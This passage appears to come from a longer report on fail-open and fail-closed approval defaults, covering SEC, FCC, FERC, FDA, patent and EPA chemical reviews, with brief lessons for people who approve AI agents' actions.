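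When the SEC reopened, its staff faced more than 900 registration statements filed during the shutdown. On 13 November, they issued guidance that let companies already on the 20-day route continue. They said they would review filings with delaying amendments in the order received (reproduced in Morrison, 2025, *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*).

### Liability for a filing nobody finished reviewing

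The automatic route did not reduce anyone's liability for false or missing information. The SEC said in its notice before the shutdown that responsibility for accurate disclosure stayed with the company and the others who prepared the filing (SEC (2025)). Davis Polk suggested that companies warn investors in the prospectus that the SEC had not completed its review and might demand significant changes later.

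In February 2026 Navan investor David McCown sued the company, its directors, some of its executives and the banks that sold the shares. The complaint, *McCown v. Navan, Inc* (2026), alleges that the offering documents left out a 39% rise in quarterly sales and marketing costs, from $68.5 million to $95 million. Shares that investors bought for $25 had fallen as low as $10.45. The Securities Act makes the defendants liable for a material omission even if they did not intend to mislead anyone, so McCown doesn't allege fraud. The directors and banks can defend themselves by proving that they investigated the filing properly.

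Navan plans to fight the case and has some arguments in its favor. EconoTimes' *Kahn Swick & Foti Opens Investigation Into Navan IPO Disclosures* (2026) points out that the prospectus told investors to expect higher sales and marketing costs. The final written arguments on whether to dismiss the case are due on 18 December 2026.

The court's decision can't settle whether a completed SEC review would have protected investors. The quarter with the 39% rise ended on 31 October, around when the shares began trading. SEC staff reading the filing earlier that month would not have had the final figures either.

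### Verizon's petition and the FCC's tied vote

Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. The law on such requests, known as forbearance petitions, grants them if the FCC doesn't deny them in time. In March 2006, with one of the FCC's five seats vacant, the commissioners split 2–2 on a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The deadline passed without an order, and the FCC announced that the whole petition "was deemed granted by operation of law."

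Verizon thus got more than the two commissioners who voted for the draft had proposed. Suppose a company asks for relief from ten rules, and two commissioners would lift six while the other two would lift none. Under a fail-open default, a tie lifts all ten. An applicant that expects a tie therefore has a reason to ask for more than any reviewer would approve.

Sprint Nextel and other competitors argued in court that the petition had failed because a tied vote normally leaves things as they are. In *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit accepted that general rule but found that Congress had replaced it for these petitions. The FCC had neither granted nor denied the request. The court said that "Congress, not the Commission" had granted it, so there was no agency decision to review.

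Judges who review a US agency's decision also ask whether its reasoning supports the result, and the FCC as a body had given no reasons. Each commissioner's position was public, but the court held that individual statements did not represent the FCC. The statement supporting the draft would have been a poor substitute for the FCC's reasons anyway, because it argued for a different result.

Sprint's side warned that the FCC could now approve any petition it liked, without court review, by doing nothing. The judges replied that this followed from the system Congress had created, and they saw no sign that commissioners had abused it. They also acknowledged that tie votes may occur in the hardest cases, which would escape review. Two members of Congress, John Dingell and Ed Markey, called for written opinions and an end to approval by inaction in response to the ruling, according to the Benton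 Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*.

### Electricity rates before and after the 2018 repair

Electricity companies and grid operators file their rates and market rules with FERC, and a filing takes effect if FERC issues no order within 60 days. In 2014 four commissioners split two to two over the results of a New England capacity auction, in which power plants compete for payments to be available when needed, so the results took effect without an order. Utility Dive reported that the consumer group Public Citizen, a party to the dispute, said the auction had raised prices by $1.4 billion, or $110 per household. Some of the increase may have been justified, but FERC never ruled on whether it was.

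Public Citizen and Connecticut sued and lost for much the same reason as Sprint. FERC can act only by majority, so the D.C. Circuit found no order to review and dismissed the case in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016).

In 2018 Congress fixed this for electricity by adding section 205(g) to the Federal Power Act. If FERC misses the deadline because of a tie or because it has too few members to vote, the law treats the missed deadline as an order accepting the filing. Each commissioner must also publish a statement explaining their view. The rates still take effect, but opponents can now appeal the order.

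The largest test came from PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM had a minimum price for certain bids in its capacity auctions, which made it harder for state-subsidized power plants to win. In July 2021 it proposed to apply the minimum to far fewer plants. The change would help nuclear and renewable generators at the expense of gas and coal plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear, Renewables Get Power Market Boost in FERC Deadlock* (2021). The commissioners split 2–2, and the new rule took effect at the end of September.

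The duty to explain has no deadline. Mark Christie, one of the commissioners who opposed the rule, wrote that he would have moved to reject it and open an investigation. When S&P Global (2021) reported this in October, the other commissioner who opposed it, James Danly, had not yet published a statement, though he later did. Parties opposed to the rule had only until 29 October to ask FERC to reconsider, so a late statement left them less time to use it. A deadline for these statements would be a simple improvement.

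FERC did not answer the requests to reconsider either. This time its silence legally counted as a refusal, which FERC dates to 29 November. The opponents then took the case to the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Provides Guidance on Reviewability of Constructive Approvals*, the court agreed on 1 December 2023 that it could review the result of the tie, then rejected the challenges. By then the rule had been in force for 26 months.

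FERC also tied 2–2 in 2021 over the Southeast Energy Exchange Market, a new transmission service across several southeastern states. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit called the outcome the "Deadlock Order" and considered it alongside FERC's related orders. Seven years before that ruling, the same court had found that a tie produced no order.

Rejecting a filing takes three votes whether FERC has five members or four, and section 205(g) doesn't change that. With one seat empty, PJM's proposal took effect with only two supporters. If filings failed when FERC issued no decision, PJM would have needed a third vote. A seat left vacant for unrelated reasons can therefore determine electricity prices.

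### Who answers when nobody decided

| Case | Who answers for the result | Record of reasons | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sales, 2025 | The company, its directors and the banks | The company's disclosures, but no SEC decision | The SEC can suspend the registration, and investors can sue for losses |
| Verizon's petition, 2006 | Congress, according to the court | Individual statements that the court would not review | Not by appeal |
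| New England auction, 2014 | Nobody, as far as the courts were concerned | A notice that the vote was tied | Not by appeal |
| PJM's rule, 2021 | FERC, as if it had accepted the rule | A statement from each commissioner | A court can overturn it |

Liability works for share sales because the company knows more about its business than the SEC does, and the people it misleads can sue it for their losses. It would have done little for Verizon's competitors and New England's households, who lost out in the other cases, because they weren't complaining of false statements. They needed an agency or a court to judge whether the requests were justified.

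The same question of who decided applies to an AI agent's approvals. If a deletion runs because a timeout expired, whoever chose the fail-open default granted the request, by the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Sprint Nextel*. The approval log should record that nobody answered, who set the default, and why. If two reviewers saw the request and disagreed, the log should keep both opinions, as section 205(g) requires for FERC's commissioners.

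The right to challenge a result is less useful once people have acted on it. Until September 2025, a formal challenge to an SEC staff decision that made a registration effective automatically suspended that decision. The SEC ended the automatic suspension that month, shortly before the shutdown, because interrupting a sale already under way could harm the company, the banks and the investors who had bought shares (Federal Register, 2025). The SEC can still issue a stop order if it later finds a false statement, but the order only suspends the registration, and investors who have already lost money have to sue to recover it.

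## Drug and patent reviews under time pressure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a target date for deciding on each new drug application, but if the date passes without a decision, the drug stays off the market. Drug reviews can therefore show how a deadline affects reviewers when silence doesn't count as approval. Disputed evidence suggests that FDA reviewers approve riskier drugs when a deadline is close. Patent examiners offer a second case, because each promotion cuts the time they get for an application, and they grant more patents as a result.

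### A target date for drugs and a 30-day default for trials

Congress introduced the target dates in 1992 as part of a bargain. Drug companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA would decide 90% of applications on time. The limit for a standard drug was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. Priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, get 6 months. No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but Congress considers the FDA's record of meeting them when renewing the fees. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

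The FDA was due to decide by 30 November 2026 on povetacicept, Vertex Pharmaceuticals' treatment for chronic kidney disease. Late in the review it asked Vertex for more information, then moved the date to 28 February 2027 so that it could study the answer. Inquisitr's *FDA defers Vertex kidney drug decision for up to 3 months* (2026) reports that Vertex's shares fell. The FDA could extend the deadline on its own, but a Texas city that needed three more months for a plat would have had to refuse it or get the owner's consent to the delay.

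The FDA has a fail-open default for clinical trials. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first send the FDA its plan. The company may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the plan, unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold". If the plan arrives on 1 March and the FDA doesn't respond, the trial can begin on 31 March.

The difference fits the cost formula, because wrongly allowing a trial does much less harm than wrongly allowing a drug to be sold. A first trial usually involves a few dozen closely watched people, an ethics board must also approve it, and the FDA can still stop it once it has begun. A drug on sale may reach millions of patients before anyone notices a rare side effect.

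### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studies the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. It estimates how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. The table gives the results for standard drugs, relative to a baseline of 1.

| Month of review | 12-month deadline (1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
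|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals moved too. Approvals of priority drugs peaked in month six, and the data from before 1993 show no similar peaks. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadline. Approvals also rose by smaller amounts in months 15 and 13, three months after the two deadlines, and in month nine for priority drugs. Extensions like the one for Vertex's drug may explain these smaller rises.

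The FDA has a good reason to finish reviews in the last month before the deadline. A drug that misses its date can no longer count towards the 90% target, so the agency gains less by approving it soon afterwards. Carpenter and Grimmer's model of a regulator with a bonus for early approval predicts the same pattern. The data support the predicted drop in approvals after the deadline for priority drugs and for drugs under the 12-month limit, but the drop under the 10-month limit was small enough to be due to chance.

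Reviewers might do all the work they would have done without a deadline and still sign the papers on the last day, so the peaks don't show that anybody skipped part of the review.

### The dispute over safety

In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, among 313 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, those approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline, 14 had such a problem, compared with seven of the other 216.

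The FDA responded that its records of approval times differed from the study's and that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The study put that share at only 31%, so the two sides may have been measuring from different dates. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready. Managers were allowed to miss a deadline if necessary.

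Carpenter corrected the data that summer. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He also published the raw data with a 151-page memo.

| Version | Severe problems, approved near the deadline | Severe problems, approved at other times |
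|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from more than four to about three. The corrected percentages are based on only about 13 drugs approved near the deadline and 11 approved at other times. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, so errors in a few approval dates could remove most of the difference.

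The 2012 study repeated the analysis with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and how many drugs already treated the condition. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The study also found more safety alerts for these drugs. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they compared near-deadline drugs only with similar drugs.

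Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had written to the journal in 2008, also challenged the 2012 paper. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reports that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant once the data are clean and the analysis includes other plausible causes. The sample contains so few withdrawals that both sides could have calculated correctly and still reached different results.

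*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* found a smaller effect using a broader measure of safety. Of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety event after approval. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This makes it less likely that mistakes in Carpenter's data explain the whole link between deadlines and safety problems.

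### Harder drugs or hurried reviewers

Drugs approved near the deadline might be riskier simply because doubtful cases take longer to decide. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* gives this some support, because drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. This also suggests that quick reviews aren't dangerous in themselves.

But difficulty does not seem to be the whole explanation, because then the drugs that took longest should be at least as risky as those approved on time. The "other" drugs in Carpenter's comparison had a better record, even though they include the late ones and may be mostly late ones, since the 2012 study found hardly any early approvals of standard drugs. Plausibly, the extra time helped, either because the FDA could examine these drugs for longer or because the companies had to supply more evidence.

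The last weeks of a review matter because the FDA then settles the warnings and instructions on the label and often consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about having to rush the labels. A hurried reviewer can therefore be right to approve a drug but still leave out a warning. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees on fewer drugs after the deadlines began. Their evidence that it consulted them even less on drugs near the deadline is weaker, because the effect was significant in only one of two models.

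The calendar provides a better test, because a drug doesn't become harder to judge just before a holiday. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 15% of US approvals came in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. The December share was 21% in a group of other countries and the European Union. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other's holiday. The drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths.

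Cohen and colleagues checked whether regulators were saving difficult drugs for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others and had not been under review for longer. There was also no surge of applications ten months earlier for standard drugs or six months earlier for priority ones, as there would have been if companies were aiming for a lenient December. In years with few approvals before December, the December rush was larger and the side effects were worse. The most likely explanation is that reviewers were hurrying to finish pending reviews before the year ended, which they apparently can do without any formal deadline.

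Reported side effects are an imperfect measure because widely used drugs collect more reports. Cohen and colleagues also ran checks on US data that accounted for how many people used each drug.

### Whether the deadlines were worth it

Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got useful drugs sooner. Even if the deadlines caused extra safety problems, they may have helped more people than they harmed. Many drugs with a black-box warning remain valuable. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure the benefits of earlier approval and don't claim that the net effect is harmful.

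The FDA might have become faster without deadlines, since the fees also paid for more staff. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies with conflicting findings. A 2003 study found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and that staffing could account for nearly all the improvement. A 2004 study attributed a 34% cut in review times to the fee programme, beyond the effect of the added resources. If the 2003 study is right, Congress could have achieved most of the speedup without deadlines. Carpenter argued in 2008 that Congress should rely less on deadlines and hire many more people.

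Forrest and colleagues found 15 studies of what influences FDA approvals apart from the clinical evidence, and ten of them mainly measured speed. Their review leaves out studies of later withdrawals, but it gives an idea of how much easier it is to measure the speed of approval decisions than their quality.

The FDA now has fewer people to meet its deadlines. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after the previous year's layoffs and early retirements. If the shortage makes reviews worse, the evidence will probably take years to appear, because safety problems often emerge long after approval.

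### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

The drug studies compare different drugs, so a hidden difference between the drugs could explain the results. With the patent data, researchers can follow the same reviewer as the time allowed for each review shrinks. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, but the time they are allowed depends on their grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10% to 15%. After five cuts of 12%, for example, an examiner has 53% of the original time.

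Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them afterwards. The data covered 1.4 million applications, and the grant rate was 29% higher at grade GS-14 than at the junior grade GS-7, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). If junior examiners granted 60 applications in 100, senior ones would grant about 77. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner twice as much time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

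Senior examiners might grant more because they are experienced and recognise a good application sooner. The patent law blog Written Description (2014) points out that earlier research by Lemley and Sampat had found that grant rates rise with experience. To separate the effect of experience from that of reduced time, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in a comment to the patent office, compared examiners with different amounts of experience within the same grade. Experience grows gradually, whereas the time allowance drops on the day of promotion, so a sudden rise in grants at that point is more likely to come from the lost time. Promotion can also bring less supervision, which might have a similar effect, but the time cuts come with a series of promotions, and supervision is unlikely to change much at every one.

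A higher grant rate doesn't prove that the extra patents are bad, because junior examiners could be rejecting good applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time are right on average, which would make the extra grants mistakes. They also report evidence that the extra patents were of below-average quality.

Under patent law, the office presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner needs a reason to reject it and usually looks for one by searching for earlier inventions that resemble it. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an examiner who runs out of time may therefore grant a patent that doesn't meet the standard. The effect is close to a fail-open default, although the examiner signs the decision and no timeout approves the application.

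### What this means for people who approve AI actions

Patent examiners who were short of time granted more applications, while Austin's planners recommended refusing plats in bulk. In both cases, hurried reviewers chose the answer that needed no specific reasons. A person who reviews an AI agent's actions will probably do the same. If approving takes one key press and refusing means typing an explanation, a tired reviewer will tend to approve. An operator can easily change this by making refusal just as quick, or by asking for a short reason before a dangerous action runs.

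Incentives, as well as workload, can influence a reviewer's decision. Cohen and colleagues suggest that drug regulators lean towards approval because everyone can see how many drugs they approve, while side effects may take years to appear. A manager who praises an engineer for an empty approval queue creates a similar incentive. But some of the damage from a bad agent action is visible much sooner. Someone may notice a deleted database within minutes, which gives the reviewer a chance to learn from the mistake.

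Removing the timeout wouldn't stop people from hurrying. The December approvals suggest that an engineer with 15 open requests at the end of a Friday shift might clear them all before going home, even if the harness would have kept them until Monday. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during a rush would get another review before final clearance. An operator could likewise hold irreversible actions approved in the last minutes of a shift until a colleague has reviewed them.

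Checking after the action has run is a weaker substitute. The FDA approves some drugs on the condition that the company completes further studies, but Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of those studies are late. Once the product is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry. Similarly, an operator who lets an agent act now and promises to read the log later may never read it.

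These effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI oversight. A drug application can run to 100,000 pages, and losing a few weeks of a long review is very different from reviewing a command for ten seconds instead of 30. FDA reviewers also risk their agency's funding if they are late. A programmer who ignores a coding agent's request until it times out usually loses only some of the agent's work, and might feel little pressure.

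An approval log needs careful reading for the same reason the drug data does. Suppose requests time out after 30 minutes, and the operator later has to reverse 20% of the actions approved in the last five minutes but only 5% of the others. Reviewers may have rushed as the deadline approached, but the difference could also arise because difficult requests take longer to review. Some late approvals may also come from a reviewer who was away for the first 26 minutes and then read the request properly.

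Unlike the FDA, an operator can run an experiment to find out. It could randomly give half of the requests 30 minutes and the other half two hours, then compare the share of harmful actions that ran in each half. Random assignment should spread the difficult requests evenly. The comparison has to include every request, even those that timed out, because looking only at late approvals would bring back the original problem.

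## New chemicals in the United States before and after silence stopped meaning yes

Until 2016, a US company could start making a new industrial chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency stepped in. In June 2016 Congress reversed that default, and a company must now wait until the EPA has made a finding about the chemical's risks. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two defaults, because the agency and the type of request stayed the same. After the change, the EPA restricted a much larger share of new chemicals and finished few reviews within 90 days. But the same law also made the safety test stricter, which seems to explain more of the new restrictions than the change in default does.

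### The rule for silence, before and after

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, though not food, drugs, cosmetics or pesticides. McLean (2020) recounts in *Three Years After* that the Act's supporters wanted the government to deal with dangerous chemicals before anyone made them, because other laws mostly applied after pollution had appeared. The Act nevertheless had a fail-open default, meaning that a chemical could go ahead if the government did not respond.

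Suppose a company sends the EPA notice of a new chemical on 1 March. Under the old rule, if the agency took no action, production could begin on 30 May. Under the present rule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the company must also wait until the EPA "conducts a review of the notice" and "makes a determination". If 30 May passes without a determination, production still cannot begin. The EPA normally has to refund the company's fee and must still make a decision. The agency can add up to 90 days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons for the extension, and a court can review them.

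If the EPA finds that a chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, production can start at once. If the chemical may be risky, or the agency has too little information to judge, it must issue an order that bans or limits the chemical. An order might require protective equipment for workers, further tests or lower releases into water. Production can often go ahead under these conditions.

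### What the EPA's silence used to mean

Before 2016 the EPA's silence was often deliberate. The agency told its inspector general that it had typically completed reviews for only about 20% of notices and "dropped" the other 80%, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023). Staff seem to have chosen which notices to drop after an initial look. Some of these chemicals presumably looked harmless, but EPA's *Day 90 Report*, a fact sheet from September 2016, acknowledges that the agency also dropped chemicals it had too little information to judge.

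Once silence meant no, the EPA had to give an explicit answer to the other 80% as well. An operator who makes the same change to an AI agent's approval gate should expect the same extra work. Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day, and an engineer spends three minutes on each of the 20 that look suspicious and ignores the rest, which then run. That takes an hour. Under a fail-closed default, the other 80 need an answer too. At three minutes each, they bring the total to five hours, but at 15 seconds each, the total is only an hour and 20 minutes. The amount of extra work therefore depends heavily on how quickly the engineer can approve harmless requests.

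Approving a new chemical became harder for the EPA because staff had to apply a stricter test, write up each finding in a form that met the new legal requirements, and publish it.

### The stricter test

The EPA had typically considered only the uses that a company knew about or intended. The 2016 law required it to consider any "reasonably foreseen" use, along with people who face greater risks than the general population. The law also made a lack of information sufficient reason for an order.

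Suppose a company plans to use a solvent only inside a sealed machine, but someone else might later spray it. Under the old test, the EPA could stop reviewing the company's notice and write a separate rule requiring anyone planning to spray the solvent to notify the agency first. Under the new test, the EPA usually responds to the possibility of spraying by issuing an order that limits the first company to the sealed machine, even though that company never planned any other use.

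When the law took effect, 334 notices were under review. The EPA counted all of them as resubmitted that day, which restarted their 90-day review periods. Companies had already agreed to pause the review period for about 200 of them, and the EPA reviewed the remaining 135 under the new test. These were the results by 19 September 2016.

| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| Cleared | 22 |
| Heading for an order | 84 |
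| Still under closer review | 8 |
| Incomplete or invalid | 13 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 8 |

Of the 106 chemicals on which the EPA had reached at least a provisional view, 79% were on track to be restricted. The share was far lower before 2016, when the agency completed reviews for only about 20% of notices and probably issued orders on fewer, since a review could also clear a chemical.

EPA's reasons for the orders make it possible to estimate how much of this increase came from the stricter test. The agency gives reasons for 199 notices, made up of the 84 in the table and 115 that it had already judged risky under the old law.

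| Reason for the order | Notices |
|---|---|
| Possible risk from intended and foreseen uses | 144 |
| Possible risk from foreseen uses only | 43 |
| Too little information | 12 |

The 115 older cases almost certainly belong to the first group, because the old test rarely went beyond intended uses. That leaves 29 of the 84 newer cases in the first group. The other 55, about two thirds, were heading for orders on grounds that the 2016 law added. If Congress had reversed the default but left the test unchanged, the EPA might have restricted 29 of the 106 chemicals, or 27%, which is much closer to the old rate.

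This estimate is rough because it covers the first three months of a new system and most of the findings were provisional. The default may also have influenced the findings, since an official who has to sign an approval may look harder for risks than one who can let a deadline pass.

### A backlog of late reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit for less than 10% of the new-chemical reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022. The figure leaves out reviews that were still open, so the rate for all notices may have been lower.

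Backlogs before and after 2016 can't be compared fairly. Under the old fail-open default, an undecided notice left the queue after 90 days, so few notices could ever be late. A shortage of reviewers would have let chemicals go on sale without a full review, instead of causing the backlog that makes a shortage visible under the fail-closed default.

The most recent count, in the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), lists 453 new chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 (92%) had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited more than a year. The council represents chemical manufacturers and wants Congress to speed up reviews, so it has an interest in publicising delays. Its tracker also gives slightly different totals further down, with 409 late out of 446.

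Government data make the council's figures plausible. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the EPA received 192 new-chemical notices in fiscal year 2024, or about 47 every 90 days. The council counts 37 pending notices that are not yet late, which is about the number to expect after the EPA has rejected or decided a few. The 453 pending notices equal more than two years of filings at that rate.

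A count of pending cases overrepresents slow ones, as it did with FERC's dam licences, so the share of all notices that end up late may be lower than 92%. The tracker also doesn't separate chemicals that the EPA has neglected from those whose makers asked for a pause.

Older totals are hard to combine with these. The EPA Office of Inspector General counted 4,514 notices received and 3,830 reviews completed between June 2016 and November 2022, but GAO counted only 2,623 notices received by November 2024. The Inspector General's count probably includes exemption requests, mostly for chemicals made in small quantities, which GAO lists separately. These requests get a 30-day review, and the American Chemistry Council acknowledges that the EPA has been clearing them faster.

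### Stopping the clock under both defaults

By September 2016 the EPA had 291 unfinished notices from before the change. The companies that submitted them had all asked the agency to suspend the 90-day limit, and it agreed every time. Officially, it had therefore missed no deadlines and owed no refunds on these notices.

The companies had little to gain from insisting on a decision. If the EPA lacked information when the 90 days ended, the law required it to issue an order, while a company that waited could send more data or negotiate better terms. After 2016, suspending the deadline mainly kept the EPA from owing a refund and being officially recorded as late, whereas extending the deadline on the Klamath River had kept silence from counting as yes.

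Even before the default was reversed, companies had agreed to suspend the review period. Reviews were already suspended for about 60% of the notices pending on 22 June 2016, and companies with doubtful chemicals were waiting while the EPA drafted orders or studied the risks more closely. The fail-open default had therefore not guaranteed an answer within 90 days for the chemicals that worried the agency most.

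### Fewer filings and older chemicals

In 2016 the EPA was receiving about 1,000 submissions a year. In fiscal year 2024 it received 192 notices and 242 requests for exemptions, less than half as many. The American Chemistry Council reports that the steepest fall came in fiscal year 2017, the first full year under the new law, and links it to uncertainty about review times. That is probably part of the explanation, but some companies may also have dropped chemicals they expected to fail the stricter test, which is one purpose of the test. Because filings fell, extra requests can't explain the backlog.

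GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers about the reviews, and 16 of them described delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and ten said it had cost them money. Nine were frustrated that they couldn't track their notices' progress. GAO chose the companies at random from those that had submitted notices, but the sample is too small to represent the industry, and GAO didn't independently check all their statements.

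Six of the 19 said that slow reviews give existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. This matters for safety as well as for business. If a factory wants to replace a toxic solvent with a safer one, workers breathe the old solvent for as long as the review is delayed. In the cost formula, the lost benefit B then includes harm to health. Similarly, when an AI agent asks to install a security update, a fail-closed default leaves the faulty version running until somebody answers.

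The American Chemistry Council also argues that manufacturers respond to unpredictable reviews by moving research and product launches to other countries, but it gives no count of these moves. Four of GAO's 19 companies said the process had harmed innovation. Companies also choose locations for reasons such as energy prices and nearby customers, so a list of foreign launches wouldn't by itself show that the EPA had caused them.

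### Pressure to clear cases

Reviewers can still approve too quickly under a fail-closed default, as drug regulators may do near their deadlines. In the summer of 2021, complaints to the EPA inspector general's hotline alleged that managers pressed reviewers of new chemicals to focus on deadlines instead of potential risks.

The resulting audit, which the EPA Office of Inspector General published in August 2023, found no evidence that the division's written performance standards explicitly included the 90-day limit. That is weak reassurance, because a manager can press for quick decisions without putting the demand in writing. The auditors also didn't assess the reviews named in the complaints, since staff had completed them under earlier procedures. The audit therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that pressure led to unsafe approvals.

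The audit did find conditions in which hurried or inconsistent work would be hard to detect. Until September 2021, the division's software didn't track edits to the records behind each decision, so a later reader couldn't easily tell who had changed a risk assessment. Of the 52 guidance documents the auditors examined, 36 were out of date and 48 had never received final approval. Reviewers had no guidance on estimating people's exposure to a chemical until 2020, when staff wrote some themselves. The division didn't have enough people to both review chemicals on time and write guidance, and it gave priority to the reviews.

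### Staff and money

The EPA told GAO that it missed deadlines mainly because it lacked resources, including staff. GAO agreed that resources mattered but also blamed poor planning. The EPA had set hiring targets in 2021 that soon went out of date, and it had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping the specialists it needed. In January 2025 GAO added that the new-chemicals division didn't follow most of the management practices GAO recommends. For example, the division had drafted a strategic plan without working out what resources each goal would take.

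The 2016 law allowed the EPA to charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of certain costs. The agency estimated those costs at $80.2 million a year, so it expected to collect about $20 million annually. It collected only $2.7 million in fiscal year 2019 and $5.5 million in 2020. The inspector general found that the EPA had overestimated how many actions would require a fee.

Refunding a fee is an odd penalty if the EPA is late because it can't afford enough reviewers, since the refund leaves the agency with even less money to pay them.

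The staff shortage has continued. In February 2026 GAO reported that the responsible EPA office had reorganised the previous October, significantly changing its workforce, and had paused its plan for hiring and keeping staff. GAO also listed both of its January 2025 recommendations as unmet. Some of the current backlog may therefore stem from decisions the EPA and the White House made long after 2016. The stricter test, the extra paperwork and the shortage of reviewers all add to the delay, and the fail-closed default keeps a chemical off the market in the meantime.

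These figures don't measure how much harm the new default prevented. Measuring that would require following the chemicals that entered the market without an EPA decision before 2016 and comparing them with those the EPA cleared or restricted after that. Some of the harm, such as cancer among workers, could take decades to appear.

### The proposals of 2026

Congress considered changing the law again this year. In January the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), which would keep the fail-closed default. When the EPA missed a deadline, its Administrator would have to explain why in writing and couldn't delegate the task. With more than 400 reviews late, these explanations could easily become form letters. Only the company could request a suspension, which could last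 up to 180 days. As with water-quality certificates, an official could still tell a company that a refusal was likely and wait for it to request a suspension.

The draft's larger change is to the safety test. A lack of information would no longer be enough for an order, and the EPA would generally have to show that harm was more likely than not. Even then, it could choose whether to restrict the chemical. The EPA could therefore let many more chemicals onto the market while silence still counted as no. Going by the 2016 figures, changing the test might affect more chemicals than changing the default.

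The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted Congress to go further. Its *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (March 2026) criticised the repeated "clock stops" and asked the committee to consider two remedies for missed deadlines: deemed approval, and a second deadline by which the EPA would have to decide on the evidence it had.

| Rule | Result if the EPA misses the deadline |
|---|---|
| Current law | The chemical stays blocked and the EPA refunds the fee |
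| House draft | The same, and the Administrator explains the delay |
| Chamber's second deadline | The EPA must decide on the existing evidence |
| Chamber's deemed approval | The company can start production |

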